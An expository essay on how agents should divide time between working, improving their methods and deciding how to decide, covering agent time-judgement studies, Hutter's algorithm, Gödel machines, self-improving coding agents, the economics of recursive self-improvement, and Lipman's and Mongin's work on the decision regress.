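To choose between running a test and thinking more, an agent needs some idea of how long each will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how well agents judge time on 222 tasks, from exam questions to research projects, using newer models than those in the controller experiment. They asked agents to work on each task "for a full" period of time, and tried three different periods per task. In separate runs with no requested period, they asked the agents how long the task would take and compared the forecast with the actual time.

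| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5 per cent of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Typical error in following a request | 2.9 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Increase in working time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |
| Typical error in forecasting its own time | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |

Keeping to a given time and predicting one's own working time are evidently different abilities. Astra kept closely to requested times but misjudged its own working time by a factor of almost three. All three agents gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the actual medians were 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. They estimated the duration of finished work well as long as the record contained clock readings. When the researchers removed these, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07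 to 5.4.

Fable was the worst at following requests about how long to work, but not necessarily the worst at rationing its reasoning. For nearly two-thirds of tasks, its score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. An agent that stops when the work is done saves time, unless the user specifically wanted it to work the full hour. Fable did respond to longer requests on open-ended tasks, where there is always more to improve. Astra sometimes filled the time without using it productively. In 158 of its runs that the researchers could classify, it put itself to sleep 14 times after apparently finishing, and it went back over earlier work in 74 runs. Stopping early can also lower the score. On one computer task, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

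Each agent ran only once per task and period, always with the same wording and at the highest effort setting. Asking for "up to an hour" might produce quite different behavior, and would better test whether an agent stops at the right time.

### Who decides what a token is worth

Training lets a model decide how much to deliberate without deliberating about it. The model trained by Kassenaar and colleagues still chooses between Short and Long for each problem, but very quickly. Its designers decided beforehand, through the rewards and the caps, how much accuracy a token must add to be worth using, as De Sabbata and colleagues did through γ. Some philosophers propose something similar when they try to explain how the levels of decision could come to an end.

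A designer is often well placed to make this choice, since the effort of making it once is spread over millions of questions. But the designer sets the same penalty per token for all of them. Someone checking a drug dose and someone settling a bet may ask equally difficult questions, yet an extra thousand tokens of reasoning is worth far more to the person checking the dose. The penalty should also rise when more questions share a budget, as the calculation by Zhai and colleagues shows, but a penalty fixed in training on single questions cannot. This may partly explain why the models in the exams kept working on whatever question was in front of them, though the experiment did not test the effect of their training.

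Almost every task in these studies also had an answer that a program could check, an advantage the designers would lack elsewhere. Without known answers, De Sabbata and colleagues could not have computed their reward, and Wen and colleagues' controller would have had no correct attempts to compare. Experimenters usually set the total budget as well. In the AgentTime runs without a requested duration, the agents decided when to stop, but nobody had put a value on their time, so we cannot tell whether they stopped too early or too late.

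## Time spent on improving and testing methods of reasoning

Time spent on a better method of reasoning is an investment, like the hour that the saver in the retirement example might spend building a reusable spreadsheet. The value of that hour depends on how much the spreadsheet helps and how often she will use it. She also has to find out whether it helps at all, which can take longer than building it.

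### Work, improvement and improving improvement

Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, divided an organisation's activities into three kinds. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003), he used "A" for the organisation's main work, "B" for improving how it does that work, and "C" for improving how it improves. For the saver, A is choosing a contribution, B is building the spreadsheet, and C is taking a programming course so that she can build better tools for all her decisions.

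Engelbart treated B and C as investments. A dollar well spent on B earns more than a dollar spent on A, but the return falls as the organisation spends more on B. He expected C to bring "a kind of compound return", because it makes B more productive, and B makes A more productive. His examples include the fairly small sum the US Department of Defense put into what became the Internet, and the quality movement in industry, in which competing companies shared what they knew about avoiding defects. He selected successes, though, and gave no figures for the return on C in general.

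He also thought the two kinds of improvement need different management. A company can plan B in advance, and nobody would install two accounting systems to see which is better. C needs several groups that try different routes to the same goal and keep sharing what they learn. C is expensive because most of the routes will not be the best one.

### How many hours to invest

A small model shows when improvement is worth the time. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an agent has H hours in total and spends the first x of them improving her method. Each hour of improvement raises what she produces in an hour of work by a share r of the original amount. Her output is then

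(H − x)(1 + rx)

One more hour of improvement takes away an hour of work, which would have produced 1 + rx, and adds r to each hour of work that remains. She should stop improving when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens at

x = (H − 1/r)/2

or at zero if this is negative. If r is 0.05 and she has 100 hours, she should spend 40 of them on improvement. Each of the remaining 60 hours produces three times as much as before, so her output is 180 instead of 100. If she has only 20 hours, she should spend none. An hour of improvement would add 5 per cent to each of the other 19, which comes to slightly less than the hour of work she gave up.

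The saver is close to this limit. If she spends an hour a year on her contribution for 30 years and r = 0.05, the best amount of time to spend on improvement in the model is five hours. This improves her work by a quarter, but her output rises only from 30 to 31.25, or about 4 per cent, because she has five fewer hours to work. She would gain much more if she could use the skill for other decisions too, because H would then include the time she spends on those.

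The answer depends heavily on r, which she seldom knows. The table shows what happens if she has 100 hours, believes that r is 0.05, and therefore spends 40 hours on improvement:

| True value of r | Best hours of improvement | Best output | Her output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 112.5 | 108 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.10 | 45 | 302.5 | 300 |

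She loses little if r is really 0.02 or 0.10, but if the improvement doesn't work she gives up 40 per cent of her output. Someone who distrusts improvement and never tries it always produces 100, which is far less than she could have produced if r is 0.05 or more. Starting with a few hours and measuring the effect would limit both mistakes, provided that a few hours are enough to have a measurable effect.

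C enters the model as y hours that make improvement itself more productive. If each of them raises r by a share s, output is

(H − x − y)(1 + r(1 + sy)x)

With 100 hours and both r and s at 0.05, the best plan is about 47 hours of work, 36 of improvement and 16 of improving improvement (C). Output is then about 204, 13 per cent more than the 180 she could reach without C. If s is below 0.025, she should spend no time on C. Without C she would spend 40 hours on improvement, so an hour of C has to make those 40 hours at least one-fortieth more productive to make up for the hour it uses.

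The same reasoning applies to any further activity. B is worth starting if an hour of it adds more than 1 per cent, because it has 100 hours to improve. An hour of C must add more than 2.5 per cent, because C has only 40 hours to improve. A fourth activity that raised s would have only the 16 hours of C to improve, so an hour of it would have to add more than 6 per cent. Engelbart is right that the effects of C multiply, but in this model each further activity has fewer hours to improve.

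In the model, every hour of improvement adds as much as the one before, which favors spending time on improvement. Engelbart expected the return on B to fall. If it did, the best x would usually be smaller, and the agent would need to know how r changes as well as its current value.

### Fixed shares of computing time

One way to do without an estimate of r is to give improvement a fixed share of the time. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a program that does this. It begins with any correct method for a problem, however slow, or just with a formal specification of the answer. While it works on the problem, it also searches for faster methods, and it divides its time in fixed proportions:

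- It spends 10 per cent writing out all possible proofs, shortest first. Whenever a proof establishes that some program always gives the right answer within a certain time limit, it adds that program to a list.
- It spends another 10 per cent calculating what those time limits are for the input at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running the program with the lowest limit so far. It runs this program for one step, then starts again with an allowance of two steps, then four, and so on, switching to a better program at the start of a round if it has found one.

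Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, and let t(x) be its provable time limit on input x. Hutter proved that his algorithm needs at most

5·t(x) + d·(time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where c and d depend on p but not on the input. Nobody needs to know p beforehand. If a much faster way of multiplying large tables of numbers exists, and someone could in principle prove that it works and how fast it is, the algorithm will eventually run within five times its speed without anyone having discovered it.

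The factor of five comes from the schedule. Restarting with doubled allowances takes at most four times the steps that p needs, and running programs gets 80 per cent of the time, so the total is at most 4/0.8 = 5 times what p needs. This division is arbitrary. If 90 per cent of the time went to running programs and the rest was split equally between the two searches, the factor would fall to about 4.4, but c and d would double.

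The algorithm's weak point is the size of these constants. It must check all shorter proofs before it reaches the one it needs, and the number of candidates doubles with each extra binary digit. Hutter's formula for c is 40 × 2^(l+1) times a factor that grows with the square of l, where l is the length of the proof in binary digits. For a proof of only 100 digits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, 40 × 2^(l+1) alone is about 10³² steps, which would take a machine performing a billion billion steps a second about three million years. Proofs about useful programs are far longer. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning against ignoring such terms.

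In the investment model, the search for proofs is an investment of enormous but fixed size. It saves more time than it takes when the input is large enough, and the theorem covers inputs of any size. A person with 100 hours can't count on recovering the time spent. The method also requires an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, so, as Hutter notes, it is no help for poorly specified problems. Even for formal problems, he has to restrict the comparison to programs with proofs, because a theorem by Manuel Blum shows that some problems have no fastest program.

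### How many trials a test takes

Outside mathematics, people usually learn whether a method works by trying it. Suppose a manager's present way of choosing staff succeeds half the time, and a new way would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Researchers commonly want a test with no more than a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that exists. By this standard, the number of trials she needs depends on how much better the new method is:

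| Success rate of the new method (old method: 50%) | Trials of each method |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 1,570 |
| 60% | about 390 |
| 70% | about 90 |
| 90% | about 20 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. At one appointment a week, she would need 15 years to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which would be large enough to be valuable. Most important decisions in a person's life come up far less often than once a week.

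However, the research standard is stricter than a decision requires. If the two methods take equal effort and the manager has no reason to favor either, she can try both and adopt the one that does better. Suppose she will make 500 appointments. She would average 275 successes if she picked a method at random and kept it, and 300 if she knew the better method from the start. If she tries each method 60 times and then keeps the more successful one, she averages about 289. She will still pick the wrong method about 13 per cent of the time, but the test is clearly worthwhile over 500 appointments.

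With 40 appointments, the best test of this kind gains her less than half a success. She can learn very little from six or so trials of each method, and she has few appointments left to use it on. For a decision that comes up only a few times, she has to judge a method by other evidence, such as other people's experience or a good argument for why it should work.

It helps if she can apply both methods to the same cases. In the most favorable situation, where the new method succeeds whenever the old one does and in another tenth of the cases, about 80 cases would be enough even by the research standard. Software developers can run two programs on the same 80 problems, but a manager who appoints one candidate seldom finds out how the other would have done.

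### Accepting a change by proof

A proof that a change is an improvement would make these trials unnecessary. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-modifying program on this principle. It has an ordinary problem solver, a part that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility function. The utility function counts the time the program uses, including time spent on proofs.

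The searching part produces possible rewrites of the program together with possible proofs. When it finds a proof that making a rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, the machine makes the rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the program, including the searching part.

If the machine leaves its code alone, the search continues and may find something better later. A rewrite must beat this alternative too, so the machine does not accept the first small gain at the expense of a larger one. This is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. Because the proof must also cover a rewrite's effects on all later rewrites, he describes the possible meta-levels as "collapsed into one". The same standard applies to B and C, and neither needs a separate rule.

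Some of his examples are decisions about how to divide time. The machine might change only how it splits its time between searching for proofs and acting, a split that Hutter's algorithm can never change. If it had a known lifetime of 100 years, it might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. This would be worthwhile if it then got at least 11 per cent more done in each of the other 90. If it were eight in the evening, the fridge were empty and the shops closed at half past, it might prove that its agent should leave for the shops at once and work out the details of the route later.

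The theorem is weaker than its name suggests because it only compares a rewrite with what the original program would have done, which guarantees little if that program is poor. If the first search is too slow to find any useful proof within the machine's lifetime, the machine never improves, yet the theorem still holds. The machine also can't make any improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges this limit and traces it to Kurt Gödel's result that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either.

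That last remark is hard to accept, because people routinely adopt useful changes on the evidence of trials, without proof. For most practical changes, nobody has axioms to start a proof from. For example, an extra tool for running tests can confuse a programming assistant, depending on how its language model was trained, even though the tool might seem certain to help.

### Accepting a change by benchmark

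That example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a short program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent reads the records of its own failed tasks, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it goes into an archive, from which the system picks the agents that will modify themselves next. The system favors agents that score well and have few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

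To save computation, the system tests promising agents more thoroughly. Every new agent first gets ten tasks. In the main experiment, on repairing real software (SWE-bench), agents that can still edit code get another 50. Only an agent that solves more than 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on 200 in total. This follows the logic of the value of computation, since a further test is useful only if it could change which agents the system builds on.

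The system produced 80 new agents in each experiment. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot (tasks in several programming languages), on the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Agent developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Agent developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
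| Agent developed on SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |

The gains are too large to be luck, and most carry over to other tasks and another language model. The exception is the agent developed on Polyglot, which gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so the search may have found little that helps with repairs across several files.

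The Polyglot results also illustrate how the test scores used to select an agent can overstate its ability. The best agent scored 38.0 on the 50 tasks used to select it and 30.7 on the whole benchmark, while the first agent scored almost the same on both. A system that picks the highest of many uncertain scores tends to pick an agent that was lucky as well as good. Chance alone produces differences of about seven points on 50 tasks, so this single case doesn't prove that selection inflated the score, but it is a good reason to test the selected agent again on new tasks.

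For the same reason, it is uncertain whether any single change helped. An agent that solves half of all tasks will often score six points too high or too low on a sample of 60, and many useful changes raise the score by less than that. The archive makes such errors less harmful, because the system can return to an agent that scored badly. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the newest working agent, one bad change made later progress harder, and the results were worse.

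In another comparison, the first agent made every change, so the agents became better at the tasks but the modifier stayed the same. In Engelbart's terms, this version had B without C. Its gains soon tapered off, and it ended below the full system. This is direct evidence that improving the improver can be worthwhile, at least over 80 rounds, but it is limited because the self-improvement covers only the program around the language model. The model itself and the rules for choosing which agents to build on were fixed. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at modifying itself, which is plausible because both involve editing code.

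A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost a substantial sum in language model fees. Testing C by itself would be much more expensive. Suppose half of the changes made by one modifier are improvements, and 60 per cent of those made by another are. Telling the two modifiers apart by the research standard would take about 390 changes from each. Testing each change on 60 tasks would require nearly 47,000 attempts, and the true number would be higher because 60 tasks are too few to assess a change reliably.

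Later systems give more attention to C. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). An agent with a modest score but excellent successors can then count for more than a high scorer with poor successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no such measure and used an agent's own score as a stand-in. Live-SWE-Agent, also described in the survey, modifies its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent also make the procedure for modifying the agent editable, and their gains extend across several fields.

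Benchmark tests can justify a change that could never be proved beneficial, but they measure only performance on the tasks they include. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes selected for raising the score might introduce security flaws or other unwanted behavior, and that repeated self-modification could make these problems worse. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and found no harmful behavior. The manager choosing staff has a similar problem if she judges a hiring method by how new employees do in their first month.

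### Whether improving the improver can sustain itself

Engelbart hoped that investment in C would compound. In the model with 100 hours it doesn't, because the agent can't turn higher output into more hours. AI research comes closer to compounding, since better models can help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this loop is now strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computing power.

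They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in a result when its cause rises by 1 per cent. The strength of the loop is the product of three such terms:

loop strength = return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

If the product is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it is below 1, the loop still helps, but progress slows unless companies keep adding resources. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, research has generally become less productive as the easier ideas have run out, so growth has depended on ever more research effort.

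For the first term, the researchers compare two growth rates. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to about a third each year, while research effort has roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate a value of about 6.5 from past models, so tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about seven points.

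The middle term is the least certain, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the product to exceed 1. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research effort about 15 per cent more productive.

They estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

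Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments. If the true gain were between 1.4-fold and twofold, the range that technical workers reported in another survey, the figure would be between 2 and 4 per cent. The loop would then need to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam separately estimates a similar shortfall of roughly five to ten times.

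But other values in the same paper support the opposite conclusion. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three, which is one of the estimates it lists, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. The average over 16 points also hides any recent change. The researchers expect that each point now adds more than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the estimate favours the view that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but it could easily be wrong. Two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

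A newer assessment suggests that AI has already sped up research considerably. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the most useful evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check it fully. Even if the assessment is right, it doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining, because companies were adding computing power and staff throughout.

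An acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose a training method has two parts that each take 50 hours of computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part took no time, the method would still take 50 hours, so it could become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with parts whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Choosing a new design for a model is harder, because researchers may have to train a large model to test it. How hard a part is to test may therefore determine whether it improves, and the parts that are hardest to test would limit how much the whole method can speed up.

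Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing more data. Knowing the share of research spending that goes on running AI models for research would help to estimate the middle term, but the paper found no public figures for it. The paper suggests experiments in which a company gives teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, though it says these would be expensive. Its cheapest alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

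## The regress of deciding how to decide

Before the saver uses her free hour, she could spend ten minutes deciding how to use it, and before that, a minute deciding whether those ten minutes would be worthwhile. The regress problem is that each decision about how to decide seems to require another decision one level up.

Savage described the problem in 1954, well before he asked about a bet on a remote digit of π. In a passage that Conlisk quotes, he wrote that it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that a person must decide on, but he suspected that any attempt to do so "leads to fruitless and endless regression".

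Suppose the bettor wins $10 for naming the digit correctly. A guess is right one time in ten, so computing the digit is worth at most $9 to her. If we add "compute the digit" to her options and give it a price, she can decline whenever the price is above $9. But to find the price, she has to learn which methods exist and how long each would take on her computer, which may take an afternoon. So we should also add "find the price" to her options, with a price of its own.

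Conlisk's problem F(P) was how much effort to spend on finding the best action. F(F(P)) is the problem of how much effort to spend on solving F(P), and the series never ends. Conlisk sees no reason to think that such a series will often converge, or that its limit would describe any real person's decision. He advises economists to stop at F(P), because F(F(P)) already seems "overly convoluted". This is sensible advice for someone building a model, but it doesn't explain why an agent may stop there. The economist Leif Johansen wrote in 1977 that at some point a person must just decide by intuition.

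The regress raises three questions that are easy to confuse. They are whether the decision can be described completely, with every level included, whether it then has a rational solution, and whether an agent with limited time could use the description. The answers can differ. The rules of chess describe the game completely in a few pages, and there is a best way to play it, but nobody knows what that is. People do stop at some finite level every day, and Lin (2014) takes the regress problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop.

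### A complete list of options

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, looked for a complete description. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or f(1), which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't.

She can read the definition of f(1), so in one sense she knows the amount. But she hasn't worked out whether the number is prime, and until she does, she treats both amounts as possible. One of them is logically impossible, because the definition determines the amount, but Lipman lets her give it a positive probability. The philosopher Ian Hacking had proposed something similar in 1967, in reply to Savage's question about π.

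If she thinks the two amounts are equally likely, neither option looks better, but testing the number first would raise her average from $100 to $150. In Lipman's model, the result of a computation such as this test depends on the true state, so it lets her rule out some states she considered possible.

Lipman therefore replaces the two actions with a larger set of procedures. A procedure begins with either an action or a computation. If it begins with a computation, it also specifies what to do after each possible result, either act or compute again. Taking the $100 at once is a procedure with no computation.

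The larger set brings new uncertainty. She may not know whether her calculator can handle a 500-digit number or how long the test will take. So Lipman adds more states to represent these doubts, then more procedures for resolving them, and so on:

| Level | Options added | What she may be unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take $100, or take f(1) | Whether the number is prime |
| 1 | Test the number before choosing | Whether her calculator can do it, and how long it will take |
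| 2 | Buy a book of algorithms, or learn a new programming language, before deciding how to test | Whether the book covers such large numbers, and how long it will take to read |

He places few conditions on her opinions about these options, and those opinions can be badly wrong. The main condition is that adding options doesn't change what she thinks of the earlier ones. This is reasonable because the modeller extends the list to predict her choice, and she doesn't go through the levels herself.

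The list is complete when it contains every way of resolving her uncertainty about anything on it. Adding another level then leaves it unchanged, which makes it what mathematicians call a fixed point. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, applies the idea to a related regress, in which someone is unsure which decision theory is correct, then unsure which higher theory should settle that, and so on.

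### Why the finite levels are not enough

The list of ways to resolve her uncertainty is, in general, incomplete even when it includes level 1, level 2 and so on through all the whole numbers. Consider a procedure that starts with a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, continues with one about the new uncertainty at level 1, then one about level 2, and never stops. Each step comes from some finite level, but the procedure as a whole doesn't belong to any of them because it always goes on to use a computation from a higher level, so the list leaves it out.

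We can't avoid this just by banning endless procedures. Suppose her first computation can return any whole number n, and she then does a computation about level n and acts. She never does more than two computations, but her plan still includes a possible computation about every finite level.

Game theorists study a similar series, in which each player has beliefs about the other's beliefs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that the probabilities at the finite levels of this series determine all the others. An agent's opinions about procedures don't have this property. For every n, there is a procedure that follows the endless one for n steps and then takes the $100. As n grows, these procedures come to resemble the endless one, but her opinion of them need not approach her opinion of it. She might be fairly content with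 each of them, since they all end in $100, but reject the endless one because it never pays.

Lipman's solution is to continue the levels beyond the finite ones. Mathematicians use numbers called transfinite ordinals for positions that come after infinitely many others. The first position after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. At level ω, the modeller collects everything from the finite levels. At level ω + 1, he adds the procedures that draw on all of those levels, including the endless one. These procedures raise new doubts, so the list continues to grow.

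The list of procedures eventually stops growing because each procedure can draw on only so many levels. Suppose, for example, that the result of a computation is always a finite string of symbols. Then neither the possible results nor the computations in any one procedure outnumber the whole numbers. Eventually we reach the first level that has more levels below it than there are whole numbers. A single procedure uses too few levels to reach all the way up to this one, so some earlier level is above all the levels it uses. The procedure was therefore already on the list. Lipman proves that the list stops growing at some level however many results a computation can return.

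The proof also assumes a limit on the number of levels that a single computation can draw on. Without this limit, every stage would add a new computation that uses information from all the levels below it, and the list would never be complete. The same difficulty appears if we count computations and states. If a computation could answer any question of the form "is the true state in this group?", there would be at least as many computations as groups. Three states form eight groups, counting the empty one, and even an infinite set has more groups than members. There would therefore always be too few states to represent the uncertainty about the options. Lipman thinks his limit rules out little, because it can be a very large infinite number. He also describes a version that relaxes the limit, in which the list may be too large to be a set.

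The problem is easier for real agents. The whole-number levels are enough if every computation has a finite number of possible results and draws on a finite number of levels, and every procedure has a limit on its number of steps. Lipman accepts a limit on steps for someone with a deadline, but he doesn't assume one in general, because in many problems there is always time for one more computation.

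### What the theorem gives the modeller

Economists who study the time and effort that thinking takes often assume that an agent who can't find the best action still chooses the best procedure for deciding. Lipman's theorem is a reply to the charge that this is inconsistent. It shows that there is a set of options that already includes every way the agent could improve her view of those options. An economist who assumes that she takes the option in this set that looks best to her therefore isn't ignoring some further level at which she might have thought again.

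She may still choose badly, because "best" means best according to the opinions she has before doing any computation, which Lipman calls "gut-level". For example, she may skip a one-second test because she doesn't know it is fast. In this respect the theorem is closer to Johansen's remark about intuition than its mathematics would suggest. Lipman separates evaluating an option, which takes effort, from choosing one, which doesn't. The regress stops because the agent can always pick what looks best without any effort.

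The theorem also gives her no method for constructing a complete list, because Lipman shows only that one exists. Nor does he derive the agent's opinions from the facts of her situation. He regards that as an important and difficult problem, because someone who doesn't see all the implications of what she knows can be influenced by how she learned it. In his example, an agent has 45,000 strategies, and one is better than the first in every case. She will probably notice this if the two are next to each other, but if the better one is in row 20,000, she may well use the worse one.

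So an economist predicting what the saver will do with her hour needs to know what she thinks of the spreadsheet, the adviser and the course on compound interest. Without that, he can explain any choice by saying it looked best to her, much as a researcher who can choose any penalty for thinking can justify any stopping time.

A smaller gap is that an infinite list may have no best option, just as there is no largest number below 1. The theorem guarantees that the list is complete, but whether it has a best option depends on further assumptions about the agent's opinions. Even with a complete list, no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure, so she can never remove all her doubts before she acts.

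### Choices that the next level overturns

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, is less optimistic. He considers whether the best choice at one level is still the best when the agent accounts for the cost of making it. His argument uses a simple version of a model he published with Bernard Walliser in 1988.

Mongin argues, against the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, that some infinite regresses are harmless. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle had attacked the idea that an action is intelligent only if intelligent planning comes before it. The planning would then need intelligent planning of its own, and so on without end, and Ryle thought this made the idea absurd. But game theory uses a similar regress without difficulty. The rules of a game are common knowledge if every player knows them, knows that every player knows them, and so on forever, and theorists can define this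 idea without mentioning infinity. For decisions, Mongin proposes to call a regress harmless if the recommended decision stays the same beyond some level.

He then describes a firm that decides how much to produce. The most profitable output depends on the wage, so the firm pays programmers to work out a rule that gives the right output for each wage. The programmers earn the same wage as everyone else, and a rule with more distinct decisions costs more to implement.

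To take invented numbers, suppose the best output is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The rule is then "100 if low, 60 if high". On a low-wage day, the firm makes $1,000 under either this rule or "always produce 100", before subtracting the cost of implementing the rule. The two-part rule costs $20 to implement and the simple one costs $10. Once the firm counts this cost, it prefers "always produce 100" on low-wage days and, for the same reason, "always produce 60" on high-wage days.

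But the firm's new second-level rule, to use one simple rule when the wage is low and the other when it is high, also has two parts. When the firm counts the cost of implementing this rule too, it does better on a low-wage day to replace it with "always use the rule 'always produce 100'", and on a high-wage day to always use the other simple rule. At the third level, the choice between these replacements again depends on the wage, so the fourth level replaces that rule too. Mongin proves that, under these assumptions, the recommended rule never stops changing as levels are added, unless the best output is the same for every wage.

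The problem is that no level includes its own cost. On a low-wage day, the firm can tell that "always produce 100" is the right simple rule only if it already knows that 100 is the best output, which is what it was paying the programmers to find out. Each level includes that knowledge but not its cost, which is counted only at the next level.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because the firm produces 100 units on a low-wage day at every level and only its way of arriving at that number changes. An owner who cared only about output could call this regress harmless. Mongin mentions a looser test, under which the choices only have to approach some limit, but he finds it less plausible. With different costs, the output can change too. If producing 90 units earned $995 and "always produce 90" cost $10 less to program than "always produce 100", the firm would switch to 90 at the second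 level.

The result also depends on the wage affecting costs at every level. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would be completely different if, for example, each level employed its own kind of programmer and those wages varied independently.

Mongin answers several objections. An economist might say that the higher levels don't matter if the model predicts behavior well. Mongin accepts that they may not matter for prediction, but he is asking whether optimizing is rational. He argues that a rational principle should still recommend the same thing when the agent applies it to her own use of the principle. He compares violating this requirement to imposing tolerance by killing the intolerant.

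Another objection is that people can reason through only a few levels. Mongin replies that infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if the steps shrink fast enough. This is true in mathematics but not very convincing about people, who need some minimum time for each thought. His better reply is that if agents optimize only up to some level, the economist still has to say whether stopping there was optimal, and needs the higher levels to do so.

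Mongin argues that some routines reach a stable answer, in reply to the objection that every principle of decision leads to a regress and optimization is therefore no worse than its rivals. For example, a firm could optimize for a few levels and after that always keep the rule it has. This may be grossly inefficient, but it gives the same answer at every later level.

Mongin says that his case is an argument, not an impossibility theorem. It challenges the claim that optimizing is always rational, because one plausible example of failure is enough to refute a claim about all cases. It doesn't show that most regresses behave like the firm's.

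Lipman noted that the conclusions of Mongin and Walliser differ from his, but the two results are compatible. Lipman puts all the levels on one list and lets the agent choose from it without effort. Mongin counts the effort of each choice at the level above, so no final choice is effortless. Whether a rational solution exists therefore depends partly on whether the final choice counts as thinking that takes effort.

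### What a second level is worth

An agent with limited time may care less about whether the levels end than about how much she loses by ignoring them. In the earlier example with a known quality curve, her answer is worth 100(1 − e^(−t/τ)) after t hours, and every hour subtracts 10. Suppose now that she knows only that τ is equally likely to be 2 or 10, and that she can't see how good her answer is while she works.

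If she has to choose one length of time for both cases, she should continue until

25e^(−t/2) + 5e^(−t/10) = 10

The left side is the average rate at which her answer improves per hour. By trial and error, t is about 2.8 hours. The table compares this with finding out τ first, before subtracting anything for the time that takes:

| Plan | Net result if τ is 2 | Net result if τ is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
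| Think for 2.8 hours in either case | 47.3 | −3.6 | 21.9 |
| Find out τ, then think for 3.2 hours if it is 2 and not at all if it is 10 | 47.8 | 0 | 23.9 |

Knowing τ is therefore worth 2.0, or 12 minutes at 10 an hour. She should find out τ if doing so takes less than 12 minutes, and otherwise just start work. The second level matters much less than the first, since thinking for 2.8 hours gains her 21.9 and studying τ can add at most 2.0.

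Most people would need more than 12 minutes to calculate that the knowledge is worth 12 minutes, so she does better to guess if she is unlikely to face the problem again.

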